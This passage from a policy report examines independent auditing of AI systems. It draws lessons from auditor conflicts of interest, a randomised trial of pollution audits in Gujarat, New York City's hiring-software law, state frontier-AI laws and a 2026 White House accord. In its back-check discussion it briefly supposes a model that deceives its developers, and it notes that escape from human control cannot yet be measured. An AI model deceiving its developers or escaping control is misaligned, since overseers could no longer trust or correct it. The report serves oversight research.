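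The study also provides little evidence about ethical harm. Its criteria for selecting findings were based on developers' published safety frameworks, which mostly concern severe dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. A finding of discrimination against job applicants would probably not have qualified.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In most industries, the company under audit chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else the next year. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client, and one with a reputation for leniency may gain new ones. This can affect the results even without bribery, because an auditor can agree to a narrow scope, accept a manager's explanation too readily, or describe a serious fault as a minor one.

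Credit ratings offer some evidence that a rating can depend on who pays for it. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

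Governments have been slow to change the arrangement. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives to tell the truth.

AI companies have even more control over who tests their models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations mentioned in 75 system cards and finds that developers did 68% of them themselves. A few outside groups did much of the rest, and some received money from the developers whose models they were helping to evaluate. Most of the funding came from a few donors, companies and governments.

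An auditor who refuses a company's money can still depend on the company for access. METR, for example, takes no payment for its assessments but needs Anthropic's permission to do them. Birhane and colleagues write that auditors with no contract can choose what to study, but they struggle to get information and have little protection if a company retaliates. Independence and access therefore tend to conflict unless someone other than the company can grant access.

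### A randomised trial with polluting factories

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows what can happen when someone other than the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit a factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But a factory could buy a report for as little as $200, often less than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors were presumably making up their readings.

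Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year trial involving 473 factories. They randomly assigned half of them to a new system with four changes:

1. Each factory had to use an auditor chosen at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Independent technicians repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits "back-checks".
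4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate the back-checks showed them to be.

Near the end of the trial, the technicians also made unannounced visits to some of the factories under the old system. At those factories, 29% of the audits had falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would probably attract less attention than very low readings.

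Under the new system, false reports of compliance were 23 percentage points less common, a drop of about 80%. Auditors who worked for factories in both groups reported more truthfully under the new system, which suggests that it changed how auditors behaved and didn't just attract more honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that factories under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely the factories' readings were spread.) The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. They also risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly, because the regulator reserved those penalties for factories far above the limit.

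This is better evidence than any available for AI, since the researchers assigned the factories at random and measured the harm itself. But the four changes were introduced together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. The researchers have some evidence, though not from random assignment, that paying for accuracy had a separate benefit in the second year. 3ie, which supported the study, reports that the regulator responded by moving to change its rules to make audits independent.

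### How far the trial applies to AI

AI auditors face the same conflict of interest as auditors in Gujarat, but some of the remedies would be harder to use for AI. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries.

Back-checks work when a second auditor can reliably show that the first one was wrong. Suppose an auditor gains *G* from a false report. A back-check happens with probability *q* and exposes the lie with probability *e*, in which case the auditor loses *L*. Lying is then unprofitable on average if

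*q* × *e* × *L* > *G*.

In Gujarat *q* was 0.2. If a second reading exposed nine in ten false reports, the penalty would have to be more than 5.6 times the gain. If an AI auditor falsely reported that a model doesn't deceive its developers, and a second team would discover the deception only 20% of the time, the penalty would have to be more than 25 times the gain with the same *q*. Such a penalty would also be hard to justify, because an honest auditor could easily have missed the same problem.

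Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that frontier companies also don't make structured, standardised statements about risk that someone could clearly prove or disprove. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Cotra values outside auditors but thinks that people who talk about "verifying" safety are claiming more than the science can yet support.

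Some parts of an AI audit are already specific enough to check. A second auditor could recalculate a hiring tool's selection rates from the same records, or retest how often a chatbot refuses dangerous requests. An auditor could also confirm whether a company ran a test it had promised. Back-checks would be a sensible addition to such audits.

Assigning auditors at random works better with hundreds of factories and many similar audit firms than with a few frontier companies and very few qualified evaluators. An auditor who has spent months learning how Anthropic trains its models might be of little use at Google. Employers who buy hiring software are much more like Gujarat's factories, so a city could run a similar trial by choosing and paying the auditors for a random half of them and letting the rest hire their own.

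The Gujarat regulator also had powers that most AI auditors lack. It could close a factory or have its water and electricity cut off, whereas an American AI company that ignores an evaluator usually risks only bad publicity. If better reporting in Gujarat worked mainly because factory owners feared the regulator, independent AI audits without enforcement might produce more honest reports but little change in behaviour.

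Finally, a government agency is the obvious choice to run the central fund, but it may not be independent either. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the US government's AI safety centre, which is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A fee on AI companies could instead pay for auditors chosen by a separate board, perhaps the standards board that Manheim and colleagues propose. The companies would still pay for the audits, but none could choose its own auditor or withhold the fee.

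### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires audits but leaves companies in charge of them. Employers that use automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor check each tool every year. They must also post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The audit uses the impact ratio to compare outcomes by sex and by race or ethnicity, so it covers one ethical harm, but it doesn't cover discrimination by age or disability. The law also doesn't require anyone to check whether the tool can identify good employees.

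In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than one employer in 20 had posted an audit.

The missing reports don't prove that the other employers broke the law. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and employers largely judge for themselves whether theirs does. Some of the 391 may not have used such a tool. Others may have decided that the law didn't apply because a recruiter had the final say. Outsiders can't tell these employers from ones that ignored the law.

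Nearly all of the published audits reported impact ratios above four-fifths. This is weak evidence that most hiring tools would pass, because an employer with a bad result has more reason to decide that the law doesn't apply and leave the audit unpublished. Suppose 400 employers use hiring tools and half of the tools would fail the four-fifths test. If 8% of the employers with passing tools publish an audit and 1% of the others do, there will be 18 reports, and 16 of them will show a pass.

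The city has done little to check whether companies comply. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the city department in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The maximum fine for a first violation is $500, so an employer might reasonably expect an audit to cost more than breaking the law.

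A better law could require every large employer to state whether it uses such a tool, including those that believe the law doesn't apply to them. The city could then check a random sample of the answers. Employers could no longer avoid the question by posting nothing, though they could still lie.

### State laws on frontier models

California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, concerns safety. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, so discrimination and loss of privacy would rarely count.

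As passed in 2025, SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain that the technology changes so quickly that detailed rules might soon be useless, but that waiting for certainty could leave people exposed to serious harm. California therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence, and gives government bodies the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Singer and colleagues say that California still needs to strengthen the groups that would do the evaluations, so for now the state has limited ability to check what companies tell it.

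The pool of experts is also small, so AI companies, state agencies and the rules for auditors all depend on some of the same people. Among the report's contributors, one writer now works at Anthropic, another works at the California Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI.

In 2026 three states went further towards outside audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised lawmakers on some of them.

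- **Illinois** passed SB 315, which requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and has rules on access, record-keeping and publication. Like SB 53, it focuses on catastrophic risk.
- **California** passed SB 813, under which a state agency will bring people together to write standards for auditors, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone else from offering or conducting an AI audit.
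- **Virginia** passed HB 797, which tells a state commission to study how to license auditors and recommend a law.

The Illinois law is the only one of these that requires developers to undergo audits, and it is too new for anyone to know whether the audits will change what developers do. California's register could keep out incompetent firms. It could also do damage if officials decided it covered unpaid researchers such as Buolamwini and Gebru, who weren't working for the companies they tested.

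### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the White House announced an accord with six companies: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each promised to monitor its models' safety, set up internal controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the process. The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies and a government task force agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

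| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene the board committee that will review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

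There is no deadline for starting or finishing an audit. Each company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the standards that the auditor might check. The auditor could help improve those standards, but would then be judging rules it had helped write.

The accord is voluntary. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the phrase "morally binding" and notes that federal legislation may follow. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". Public promises can still have some legal force, because American consumer-protection law prohibits companies from deceiving customers. But a company that openly withdrew from the accord would be hard to accuse of deception.

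Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, identifies a larger gap in the accord, which doesn't say who is qualified to do an assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could give evaluators months inside its offices while another paid a consultant to read its policies, and both would have kept their promise. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the criticism is correct.

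The accord is about safety, but each company will decide what its own controls cover. An auditor might examine protection against misuse without checking for biased medical advice. The accord also doesn't cover developers that didn't sign it, including Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese company.

Taken together, American rules and promises on AI audits leave large gaps:

| | Outside audit | Subject |
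|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Required every year | Ethical harm: discrimination by sex and race in hiring |
| California, SB 53 | Not required | Safety: catastrophic risk |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Required every year | Safety: catastrophic risk |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Rules for auditors only | Depends on standards still to come |
| Virginia, HB 797 | Study of licensing only | Undecided |
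| White House accord | Promised, with no completion date | Safety: companies' own controls |

None of these laws requires an auditor to check whether a product works. Lawmakers have in effect accepted that performance is for the company to judge, even for software that rejects job applicants. The laws require audits for discrimination only in hiring, and only in one city. They don't require any audit of how companies treat the workers who label data.

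### Audit-washing

A weak audit can be worse than none if it leads people to stop asking questions. Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu called this "audit-washing" in a 2022 report for the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, which Computer Weekly summarises in *AI accountability held back by ‘audit-washing’ practices*. Many technology companies assess themselves. Others bring in outsiders but have them measure the company against its own goals instead of an external standard. The White House accord would allow the second approach, since each company writes the internal standards for its controls.

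A company can mislead people this way even with a genuine result. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition, claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" under a method used by the American Civil Liberties Union. Even if that was true, it didn't address the legal actions over how the company had collected people's photographs, and it distracted from that violation of privacy.

Companies can also use an audit of harm to avoid questions about performance. Raji, Xu and colleagues mention that HireVue, whose software assesses job candidates, was criticized for focusing on fairness and drawing attention away from harder questions, such as whether a product is valid. This case is awkward for people who want auditors to ignore performance, because a company could use the harm audit they ask for to advertise a product that doesn't work.

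*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a critic of AI companies, argues that safety evaluations shift the burden of proof, so that outsiders have to show that a model is dangerous when the company should have to show that it is safe. It also says that evaluators aren't as independent as they claim. The first objection is a good one, particularly when a test that finds nothing is treated as a pass. But an audit can put the burden back on the company. If auditors could return a verdict of "insufficient information", as Huang and Hooker recommend for insurance, and the company couldn't release a model without a pass, it would have to produce the missing evidence.

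Goodman and Tréhu want every audit to state who did it, which parts of the system it covered, at what stage, and against what standard. They think auditors shouldn't have to invent the standard themselves. The Ada Lovelace Institute has suggested citizen panels to help examine systems that affect many people, which could help decide which harms an audit should look for. Clearview would have found it harder to reassure people with its test if the result had come with a statement that nobody had examined where the photographs came from.

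Desai adds that assessors should disclose their business ties to the company, meet minimum qualifications and have someone else review their work. Desai also warns that an expensive process could exclude smaller developers. One way to limit the cost is to match the audit to the risk, so that a small company selling a scheduling assistant doesn't face the same examination as the developer of a model that can break into computer networks.

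These remedies improve the audit but don't require anyone to act on it. The Belfer Center study compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended similar formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes. For example, a law could give a company 60 days to respond to each serious finding by fixing the problem, disputing the evidence or explaining why it accepts the risk. The auditor would then repeat the test. If publishing the details would help criminals, the company could send the details to a regulator and publish only which of the three responses it gave.
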